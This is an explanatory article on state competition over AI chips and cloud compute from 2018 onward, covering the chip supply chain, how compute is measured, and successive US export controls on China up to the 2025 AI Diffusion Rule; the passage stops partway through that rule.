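# Competition between states over AI chips and cloud infrastructure, 2018 to 2030

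## What AI chips and clouds are, and how states count them

AI chips are processors built for the calculations used in artificial intelligence, and clouds are data centres whose owners rent out computing power over a network. A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands make the chips, their parts or the machines used to produce them, and five American companies own most of the chips in use. Since October 2022 the United States has used this position to hold back China's progress in AI, chiefly through export controls, which forbid sending an item to certain places, users or uses without a government licence. Its earlier controls, from 2018 on, covered particular companies and chipmaking equipment. China has responded with its own chips and export rules, while governments elsewhere have begun to pay for computing capacity of their own. By late 2026 the contest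 had spread from selling chips to renting them.

States are competing over compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Unlike ideas or software, compute is physical. It requires factories, electricity and buildings, so a government can count it, tax it or stop it at a border.

### Why one chip is not enough

A large AI model consists mainly of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. To train a model, a developer feeds it batches of text or images, and computers adjust the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. To run the model, which engineers call "inference", computers use the finished parameters to calculate an answer to a user's request. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, as Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures*. An AI chip does thousands of these multiplications at once, while an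 ordinary processor does a few.

Nvidia's H100, the chip that most people in the field use as a yardstick, has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations (single additions or multiplications) per second on 16-bit numbers. In practice a developer might get 40% of that. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one H100 some 8,000 years, and 50,000 of them about two months. Leading AI projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

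Running a model takes less work per request than training it, but memory is a constraint. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing one copy of the model takes 13 of them. In both training and running, the chips must also exchange results constantly, and a chip sits idle while it waits for results from the others. Buyers therefore want chips in large, tightly wired groups, and a thousand chips in one hall are far more useful than a thousand scattered over a thousand offices.

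### From a drawing to a rented chip

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, using specialised software. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, among the dominant suppliers of such software. Google, Amazon and AMD, all American, design competing chips, as does Huawei in China. At the end of 2025, Nvidia accounted for about half of all the AI chips the five companies had sold and more than 66% of the computing capacity in use, by Epoch AI's count; Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of that year's chips. Nvidia's lead may have narrowed since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

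Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but rely on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to manufacture them, so nearly all the world's AI chips come from one company. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though it is also building in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that TSMC has the vast majority of world capacity for the most advanced production processes, the 3-nanometre class. To print circuits this fine, TSMC needs lithography machines that project patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes these machines.

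China's strength is earlier in the supply chain, in minerals. The think tank ORF Middle East (2026) estimates that China accounts for 60–70% of rare-earth mining, nearly 90% of rare-earth processing, and most of the world's gallium and germanium, which chipmakers also use. China's larger share of processing matters because a country that opens a mine still has to send the ore somewhere for refining. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy also originates in China, Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*.

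To be useful for AI, the processor also needs memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed close enough to the processor to supply it with data very quickly. It is the most expensive component of the finished product, and most of it is made by SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes a photograph of an H100 with six HBM stacks around the processor. Most versions of the H100 use five of the six.

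TSMC joins memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging, using its own process, CoWoS. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced processor silicon. TSMC could in principle make far more AI processors by making fewer processors for phones. Little HBM or CoWoS capacity can be diverted in this way, because AI chips already take nearly all of both. Epoch AI judged memory to be perhaps the tightest limit on output in late 2025. A state that wants to hold back a rival's chip production can therefore target memory or packaging as well as processors.

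The Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble most of the world's AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware. A standard server holds eight chips, and Nvidia's recent models cost around $50,000 per chip. The largest systems link 72 chips in one rack, and a data centre holds rows of racks. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large AI data centres were in operation or under construction in July 2026. Their combined computing power equalled about 12 million H100s, or some 27% of the AI compute then deployed. Three of the top 60 were in China.

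The last link in the chain is the cloud customer, who signs a contract, sends work over the internet and gets results back, perhaps from another continent. Lawyers call this remote access, meaning that the customer uses the chip but never takes possession of it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three biggest cloud companies and almost certainly rent out the most AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Oracle and the smaller specialist CoreWeave, both American, are also important. Some of the best-known AI companies are cloud customers. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

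### Operations, H100 equivalents and megawatts

A speed in operations per second means little until one knows how long the numbers are. As a rough rule, a chip that works on numbers of half the length works twice as fast, so a seller can double a chip's advertised speed by quoting it at 8 bits instead of 16. US export rules cancel this effect by multiplying speed and length. The product is the chip's total processing performance, or TPP:

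TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

For the H100 at 16 bits, this gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip reaches about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is also about 15,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The speed must be the one for ordinary, "dense" grids of numbers. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for grids in which half the entries are zero, and an exporter who used that speed would get a TPP of more than 31,000. American officials compare the result with legal thresholds to decide whether a chip needs a licence.

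TPP measures arithmetic but ignores memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast a model runs. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, written for Epoch AI, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Counting only operations would have badly underestimated the growth in what the hardware could do. Comparing countries this way could likewise underestimate one that has slower chips with plenty of fast memory.

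To add up different makes of chip, researchers convert them into H100 equivalents. Epoch AI divides each chip's top speed at 8 bits by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. If a chip cannot work at 8 bits, Epoch compares 16-bit speeds instead. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents. The unit is convenient, but it leaves out the same aspect of performance that TPP does.

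Governments that plan power grids, and analysts who watch building sites, tend to count in megawatts instead. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, which needed over 10 gigawatts, or around 670 watts each, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A figure in megawatts may cover only the chips or the whole data centre, which draws roughly twice as much because of cooling, networking and other overheads. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so two countries with equal megawatts can have very different amounts of compute. The efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% each year, and Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does three times as much per watt as its A100 of 2020.

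### Who has the compute

The United States has 72% of the AI compute that has gone into use since 2022, according to the newest estimate by country, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (27 October 2026). China has about 10%, including the chips it makes itself, and all other countries together have less than a fifth. The American share is still rising, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, as the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share by number of chips was 18%, nearly double its share of compute, because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips.

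Epoch AI built this estimate from customs records and data on domestic production. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so researchers can track them from one place. This improves on the older method of listing known machines. The data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and the Federal Reserve (2026) warned readers to treat its figures for China, which came from verified systems, as a lower bound. But customs forms record only what exporters declare. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China up to the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. This wide range makes the Chinese share much less certain than the American one.

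The count by owner uses different evidence. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It starts from what chip companies disclose. Nvidia, for instance, has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the customers' own spending figures. The method has gaps, and a sizeable minority of chips ends up under "Other". Nvidia also books a sale when it delivers to a server maker, weeks or months before the chip is used. Some data centres have several owners, so the listed owner may be only one of them.

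Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, half of China's share in the count by country. Smuggling probably explains a good part of the difference, because the count by owner leaves out smuggled chips. If a third of China's compute is smuggled, including it would raise the 5% to about 7.5%. The rest of the difference may come from errors in either estimate and from the different periods they cover.

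AI hardware can also lawfully be owned in one country and located in another. American cloud companies build data centres all over the world, so one in Malaysia or Ireland may belong to a firm in Seattle. According to Oxford Internet Institute research cited by the consultancy Deloitte, only 34 countries host any AI compute that outsiders can rent, and only 24 have the kind suited to training. American and Chinese companies manage 90% of AI compute. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found the same split between ownership and location along the whole supply chain. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine of the positions they recorded in the chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnam hosts four, but its own firms hold only one. They point out that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to give a government control.

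The owner of a chip also does not always decide what it computes. When OpenAI trains a model on Microsoft's hardware, a count by owner lists that hardware under Microsoft. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* added estimates of how much compute five leading developers use, whoever owns it. An Epoch AI analysis from May 2026 had already concluded that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. The national total is therefore a loose guide for a government worried about the most capable models, which may learn more from how much compute one developer can gather in one place.

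### Hubs, and what a state can do with them

Political scientists call the power that such concentration brings "weaponized interdependence". Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, observe that networks tend to grow unevenly, until a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. To exploit a hub, a state needs effective legal authority over it and domestic institutions that allow it to use that authority. It can then watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term more broadly, as a condition in which an actor exploits its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over the others.

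Their standard example is SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other instructions for international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States used SWIFT data to find organisations funding terrorist groups, and in 2012 the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT into cutting off Iranian banks, as Lawfare recounts.

Chips fit the chokepoint half of the theory well. A buyer who cannot deal with Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers cannot get the best hardware elsewhere. The fit is looser because the United States does not directly control all of these companies. It has direct authority over Nvidia, but ASML answers to the Dutch government, TSMC to Taiwan's, and SK Hynix and Samsung to South Korea's. Washington must either persuade those governments or apply its own law to foreign goods made with American technology, as its foreign direct product rule does.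 China also holds a hub of its own, in minerals.

Export controls on chips also take effect more slowly than exclusion from SWIFT. A bank loses access to SWIFT the day it is excluded, but a chip keeps working after its maker's government turns hostile. Export controls therefore cut off future chips without affecting the existing stock. Their effect grows as that stock becomes outdated, which happens fairly quickly. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

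The panopticon effect, in which a state gathers information through networks it controls, hardly applies to chips. Sellers can't see where servers go after they leave the warehouse, which is why estimates of smuggling differ by a factor of five.

A cloud provider, by contrast, keeps the hardware, knows who pays the bill and can end the service within minutes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, points out in *An Overview of Global Cloud Competition* that even if the customer encrypts its data, the record of when and how heavily it uses the machines may be useful to an intelligence service. Renting out a chip therefore gives the provider's government both of Farrell and Newman's powers, which it would soon lose if the chip were sold. This is the best argument for letting a rival's companies rent chips they are not allowed to buy. The argument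 against it is that those companies can still train models on the chips and then download the models.

Clouds also depart from the theory because their value to a user depends much less on how many others use them. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so a rival system with few members is worth little. A company that loses its American cloud provider, however, can train the same model with a Chinese or European one if that provider has enough good chips. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) accordingly treats the cloud as a field with two powers, and studies how far American and Chinese data centres each reach. The government of the country where a data centre stands can also send inspectors, cut the electricity or seize the machines, whatever the law says in the owner's home country.

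Finally, the hubs belong to companies, a complication Gjesvik examines in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence* (2022). Nvidia and Amazon lose revenue whenever Washington closes a market to them. Foreign customers who fear a sudden cut-off have a reason to look for other suppliers, and that reason grows stronger each time Washington uses the chokepoint.

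## 2018–2024: chips become an object of export control

In April 2018, the US Commerce Department banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, for seven years. ZTE had made false statements to officials while settling a case over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. It depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then settled for a fine of $1 billion, and the ban ended in July. The ban punished one company for a specific offence, but by 2024 the US was blocking sales of the fastest AI chips to almost every buyer in China, regardless of the buyer's conduct.

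### Reaching Huawei through Taiwan

The US government's usual tool against a single company is the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, used it against Chinese supercomputers as early as 2015. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it listed four organisations that year because officials believed their machines were used for nuclear weapons work. BIS added five more in June 2019.

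The United States added Huawei, which makes network equipment and designs its own chips, to the Entity List in May 2019. The listing covered goods shipped from the United States, but it covered foreign goods only if American parts made up more than a quarter of their value. Chips that TSMC made in Taiwan to Huawei's designs contained far less than that, so TSMC went on supplying Huawei.

BIS closed the gap in 2020 by extending its foreign direct product rule. From May, the rule covered chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American machines or software. In August, BIS widened it to any chip from such a factory if Huawei was a party to the deal, regardless of who designed the chip. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September. The controls now depended on how a factory made a chip, and every advanced chip factory in the world used American equipment.

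In 2018 the Dutch government allowed ASML to sell an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese chipmaker. American officials lobbied against the sale, and the Dutch did not renew the licence when it ran out in mid-2019. Without these machines, a factory must print its finest circuits in several passes on older equipment, which takes longer and ruins more chips. In December 2020 BIS also put SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on the Entity List.

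These measures applied to particular companies and the machines they needed. Chinese companies that were not on a list, such as Alibaba and Tencent, could still order as many of Nvidia's best chips as they could pay for.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

American officials had long followed what they called a sliding scale, which let China buy advanced technology as long as it stayed a couple of generations behind. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, dropped that approach on 16 September 2022, saying that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Under a sliding scale, the limit on exports rises as technology improves, so an older chip eventually becomes legal to sell. Aiming for the largest possible lead allows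 the limit to stay fixed while the chips on sale elsewhere get faster every year.

The restrictions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine encouraged Sullivan, who said they had forced the Russian military to use chips from dishwashers. He concluded that export controls could prevent sales and might also weaken an adversary's forces over time.

As part of the same strategy, the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden had signed that August, provided $52 billion for making and researching semiconductors in the United States. Sullivan said this was more than the real cost of the Manhattan Project. About $39 billion of it was for grants to companies that build or expand factories, and those companies could also claim a 25% tax credit. By the end of 2024 the Commerce Department had agreed to grant up to $6.6 billion for TSMC's plants in Arizona and up to about $7.9 billion to Intel.

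The act was meant to make the United States less dependent on factories in Taiwan, but it also restricted investment in China. A company that takes a grant may not substantially expand its advanced chipmaking there for ten years. Samsung, which has plants in the United States and China, had to accept this restriction to receive its grant.

### The rule of October 2022

In August 2022 BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring licences for sales of its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to China. A general rule followed on 7 October. It required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions at once:

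- its total processing performance (TPP), as BIS later named the measure, came to 4,800 or more; and
- it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting memory.

A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. BIS had in effect set the threshold just below Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

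BIS aimed the second condition, on the speed of links between chips, at training, in which slow links leave fast chips waiting for one another's results. Because a chip had to meet both conditions to be controlled, BIS did not restrict fast chips that work mostly alone, such as many of those in gaming computers.

BIS set a "presumption of denial" for most applications, meaning officials refuse the licence unless the applicant gives them good reason to grant it. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and supplies for Chinese supercomputers, and it required American citizens and companies to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Two new foreign direct product rules applied the method first used on Huawei to AI chips and supercomputers in general.

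The Bureau of Industry and Security gave military and human rights reasons for the controls. It argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and was using AI to monitor its own citizens. These reasons don't by themselves explain why the rule also covers online shops and video apps. To justify that, the bureau cited "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. If an exporter can't tell which chips will end up in a weapons laboratory, only a restriction on the whole country will keep them out.

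Sullivan's aim justifies restricting good chips whatever their use in China, because any Chinese use of them reduces the American lead. By BIS's stated reasons, the controls succeed if Chinese weapons programmes have less computing power, whereas Sullivan's aim requires China as a whole to have less.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the rule into force before asking for public comments. Chipmakers complained, and BIS replied a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts.

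### Slower links, same arithmetic

The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid them by making chips that failed to meet one. For China, it made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links but barely any change in their speed at AI arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* lists the new link speeds as 400 and 450 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. The H800 was legal even though its TPP was more than three times the limit.

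The slower links limited training less than BIS had hoped. Engineers can arrange a training run so that chips keep calculating while they exchange results, which hides much of the delay. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months. BIS concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training. The H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months when BIS stopped its sale in October 2023.

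### The revision of October 2023

BIS now dropped the limit on links. If it had kept only the TPP limit of 4,800, however, a Chinese company could have bought three chips with a TPP of 1,600 in place of one at 4,800. If it had lowered the limit to 1,600, the rule would have caught gaming chips and old data centre chips that officials had no wish to control. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density:

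performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor in square millimetres

A newer manufacturing process lets a chip do more arithmetic per square millimetre, so density roughly indicates how modern a chip is. Modern chips also tend to use less energy, which makes it cheaper to combine many small ones. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the area used to calculate density includes memory built into the processor but not separate memory stacks.

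For a data centre chip going to China, the new limits worked as follows.

| What the exporter needs | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| A full licence, normally refused | 4,800 or more | any |
| A full licence, normally refused | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Clearance from BIS after 25 days' notice | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Clearance from BIS after 25 days' notice | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |
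| Nothing under this control | all other chips | all other chips |

Chips that Nvidia neither designed nor marketed for data centres were exempt from the control if their total processing performance (TPP) was below 4,800, and needed only 25 days' notice if it was above that. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a performance density of about 19, so it was far over the limits, as was the H800.

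BIS also began requiring licences to export the chips to more than 40 other countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because officials feared that buyers there would pass them on to China. BIS expected to approve most applications, unless the buyer belonged to a company from China or another country under an American arms embargo.

BIS also restricted buyers by where they were headquartered, after seeing reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running them in data centres outside China. It required a licence to supply a controlled chip anywhere in the world to a company if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, were in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under American arms embargoes. In CSET's examples, officials would probably refuse an H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, approve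 one for the Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud, and decide case by case on a Tencent subsidiary in Germany.

It was the first time BIS had used the location of a customer's headquarters to stop evasion. The requirement has outlasted several changes of policy, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. But it covered only the supply of chips, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from an American cloud provider. In 2023 BIS asked the industry for comments on such rentals but did not restrict them.

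China's own chip designers faced a separate obstacle because they relied on factories abroad, above all TSMC. TSMC cannot work out a chip's TPP from the files a customer sends, so BIS told factories to make further enquiries if a design had more than 50 billion transistors and would use HBM, a combination typical of AI chips. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) reported that BIS also put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the Entity List.

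### Why the H20 stayed legal

The research firm SemiAnalysis called the new rule "incredibly strict". Three weeks later, its analysts reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China. They described the chips as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density.

The most important of the three was the H20. It uses the same processor as the H100, with an area of 814 square millimetres according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100*, but with much less of its arithmetic available. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. Both give the same result:

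148 × 16 = 2,368

296 × 8 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 needed no full licence. Its TPP of 2,368 was less than half of 4,800, and although that was above 1,600, its density of 2.9 was well below 5.92. It came much closer to falling under the rule on 25 days' notice. Its density was within the range from 1.6 to 5.92, and it was exempt only because its TPP was below 2,400. If the chip had performed 150 trillion operations per second at 16 bits instead of 148 trillion, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS. The last test, for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more, starts at a density of 3.2, also just above the H20's.

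The other two chips were equally close to the limits, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*. The L20 had a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.13. The L2 had a higher density, 5.2, but its TPP of 1,544 kept it outside every category.

The H20 was less than one-sixth as powerful as the H100 by the measure BIS had chosen, but Patel and colleagues found it more than 20% faster at running large language models. This is because the H20 has more memory (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35).

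Memory matters because the speed of reading from it can limit how fast a chip generates text. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, for example, fills 70 gigabytes. The model writes its answer one token, or fragment of a word, at a time, and the chip must read all 70 gigabytes from memory for each token. The H20 can do that about 57 times per second and the H100 about 48 times. Each token also takes about 140 billion arithmetic operations, which either chip finishes in a small fraction of the reading time.

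The H20's advantage depends on how many requests it handles at once. A chip can read the model's parameters once and use them for many requests, so the reading time stays about the same while the arithmetic grows. On this simplified calculation, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous requests, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. The H100 is also much faster at training and at processing a long question before the answer starts.

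The thresholds did not account for the H20's strength, its memory speed, because neither TPP nor density includes it. The old limit on links had also left memory out. BIS had written its rules to stop China from training advanced models, and the Institute for Progress points out that running models was a smaller part of AI development at the time. From late 2024, developers increasingly relied on models that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, and on training methods in which a model produces much of its own practice material. Both use a lot of the kind of computing that suits the H20.

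The H20 was legal to sell, but exporters could not knowingly supply it for a Chinese "supercomputer", which BIS defined as a system with at least 200 quadrillion operations per second at 32 bits (or half that at 64 bits) in a space of up to 41,600 cubic feet. The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach this speed and easily fit in that space, but it used the chip's speed in a shortened 32-bit format. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed, the figure would be about 4,500. Either number is small for a company that trains large models, so legally sold H20s could easily end up in a system covered by the supercomputer restriction.

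### Memory, December 2024

Chinese companies could also try to make their own chips, but they needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea or the United States. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted HBM exports in December 2024. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) sets the limit at 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory stack, and notes that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. BIS measured speed per area for the same reason as in 2023, to stop buyers from avoiding the limit by using more, smaller stacks. By default, it would refuse licences to export HBM to Chinese companies but approve them for foreign companies' plants in China.

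The control did not apply to HBM that a manufacturer had packaged with a processor. Nvidia could therefore ship 96 gigabytes of HBM to China inside an H20, while Samsung could not ship HBM stacks on their own. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that its limits on finished chips already dealt with packaged memory. That makes sense if the aim is to stop Huawei from building processors, because a buyer can't remove the HBM from an H20 and use it in another chip. But the control does not limit how many models China can run on H20s.

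BIS was also late to restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM). News of the plan had leaked almost six months earlier, and Huawei used the time to stockpile about a year's supply, according to the Institute for Progress. The wider December 2024 package tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment again and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

### The argument over denial

Saif Khan, then a researcher at CSET, had argued before 2022 that chipmaking equipment was the best place to apply pressure. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made most of it, and China would need many years to replace the most advanced machines. Khan wanted the three countries to impose broad controls on the equipment so that China would stay dependent on imported chips, which the exporting countries could then refuse to military and police users while selling them to everyone else.

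The October 2022 rule was broad on both. Within days of its release, Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS saw four parts that supported each other. The United States was denying China the best AI chips, the software to design its own, the machines to manufacture them, and the parts to build such machines. Each part blocked a way around the one before it. A ban on chips alone would have pushed Chinese buyers towards Chinese factories, but the limits on machines were meant to stop those factories from meeting the demand. Allen added that this would work only if the Dutch and Japanese governments joined in, and both restricted exports of more equipment in 2023.

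The American chip industry objected that the controls would help its Chinese competitors. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned, in a statement quoted by Fierce Electronics, that overly broad controls that other countries did not share would "encourage overseas customers to look elsewhere". A member of Congress passed on a similar complaint from a constituent, who expected foreign products, including Chinese ones, to fill the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it shared the worry about unilateral controls and had kept them as narrow as it could.

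The objection is mainly that the ban shifted Chinese demand to domestic chip designers. Before 2022, Chinese companies that wanted to train models had good reason to buy from Nvidia, whose chips were better and whose software their engineers already knew. Chinese designers had few customers who could help them test and improve their products. The ban gave them customers and money, while American companies lost revenue that they could have spent on research.

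Supporters of denial answered that China had decided to replace foreign chips long before the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2024 that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades. This is a good answer to the claim that the controls gave the Chinese government its ambition, but a weaker one to the point about customers, because Chinese companies kept buying American chips for years while their government wanted Chinese ones.

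Which side is right depends largely on whether Chinese factories can produce good chips in large numbers without the best machines and memory. If they can, the controls have given them a protected market, but if they can't, the extra demand only raises prices and lengthens waiting lists. The answer also depends on the time frame, since a supporter of the controls who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive can accept that China will eventually become independent, while a company that plans to sell chips for decades can't accept that outcome.

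Several predictions from these years were specific enough to test later. In 2023 CSET expected Chinese companies to fall back on stockpiles and weaker chips, and their clouds to lose ground to American ones abroad. Allen's argument implied that China would make few competitive AI chips as long as the limits on machinery held, and that its developers would have much less computing power than American ones. The industry expected Chinese suppliers to take over the market that Nvidia had to leave. The industry's prediction is better tested by whether China's total output of AI chips grows faster than its earlier plans and investments implied than by Nvidia's share of Chinese sales, which a ban on its best chips would lower even if Chinese output grew no faster than planned.

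The effect on Chinese weapons is much harder to check. A weapons laboratory needs far fewer chips than a large AI company, so it could have enough even if the country's commercial developers are short of them. CSET called the military effect "an open question" in 2023, and it can't be answered from public counts of chips.

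## 2025 to January 2026: from rationing chips by country to selling them

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that required a licence to send advanced AI chips to almost any country. Until then it had required licences for China, the other countries under American arms embargoes, and about 40 more where it feared diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to users who lacked the required licence. The new rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, also limited how much computing power most countries could buy. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip that Biden's officials had banned.

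### Three groups of countries

BIS sorted countries into three groups. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes them in detail.

| Group | Members | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No licence and no limit, if the buyer's parent company is also from this group |
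| Middle group | Every country in neither of the other groups, such as India, Singapore, Israel, Poland and Saudi Arabia | A licence, normally granted until the country reaches its cap and refused after that |
| Embargoed countries | Macau and Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran | A licence, normally refused |

As in 2023, BIS looked at who owned the buyer as well as where the buyer was. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gives the example of Volvo, the Swedish carmaker, which would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it.

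### The country cap

BIS gave each country in the middle group a cap of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap works out as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

BIS set the cap in TPP, so a country that bought faster chips would have received fewer of them. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, and the same cap would have allowed only about 22,000 of them.

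A buyer outside the embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these orders did not count towards its country's cap. The Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the overwhelming majority of orders were this small, and that many came from universities and hospitals. A government could double its country's cap, to about 100,000 H100s, by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, energy and technology security.

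### Approved data centre operators

The larger exemption was for companies that BIS had vetted. BIS offered two kinds of approval, and chips bought under either did not count towards a country's cap.

A company from the United States or a close ally could apply for "universal" approval, which let it build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the allied group and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 of them in the middle group, including as many as 70,000 in a country such as Malaysia, more than Malaysia's entire cap. A company a tenth of that size could have placed only 7,000 there, so the percentages favoured the biggest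 operators, nearly all of them American.

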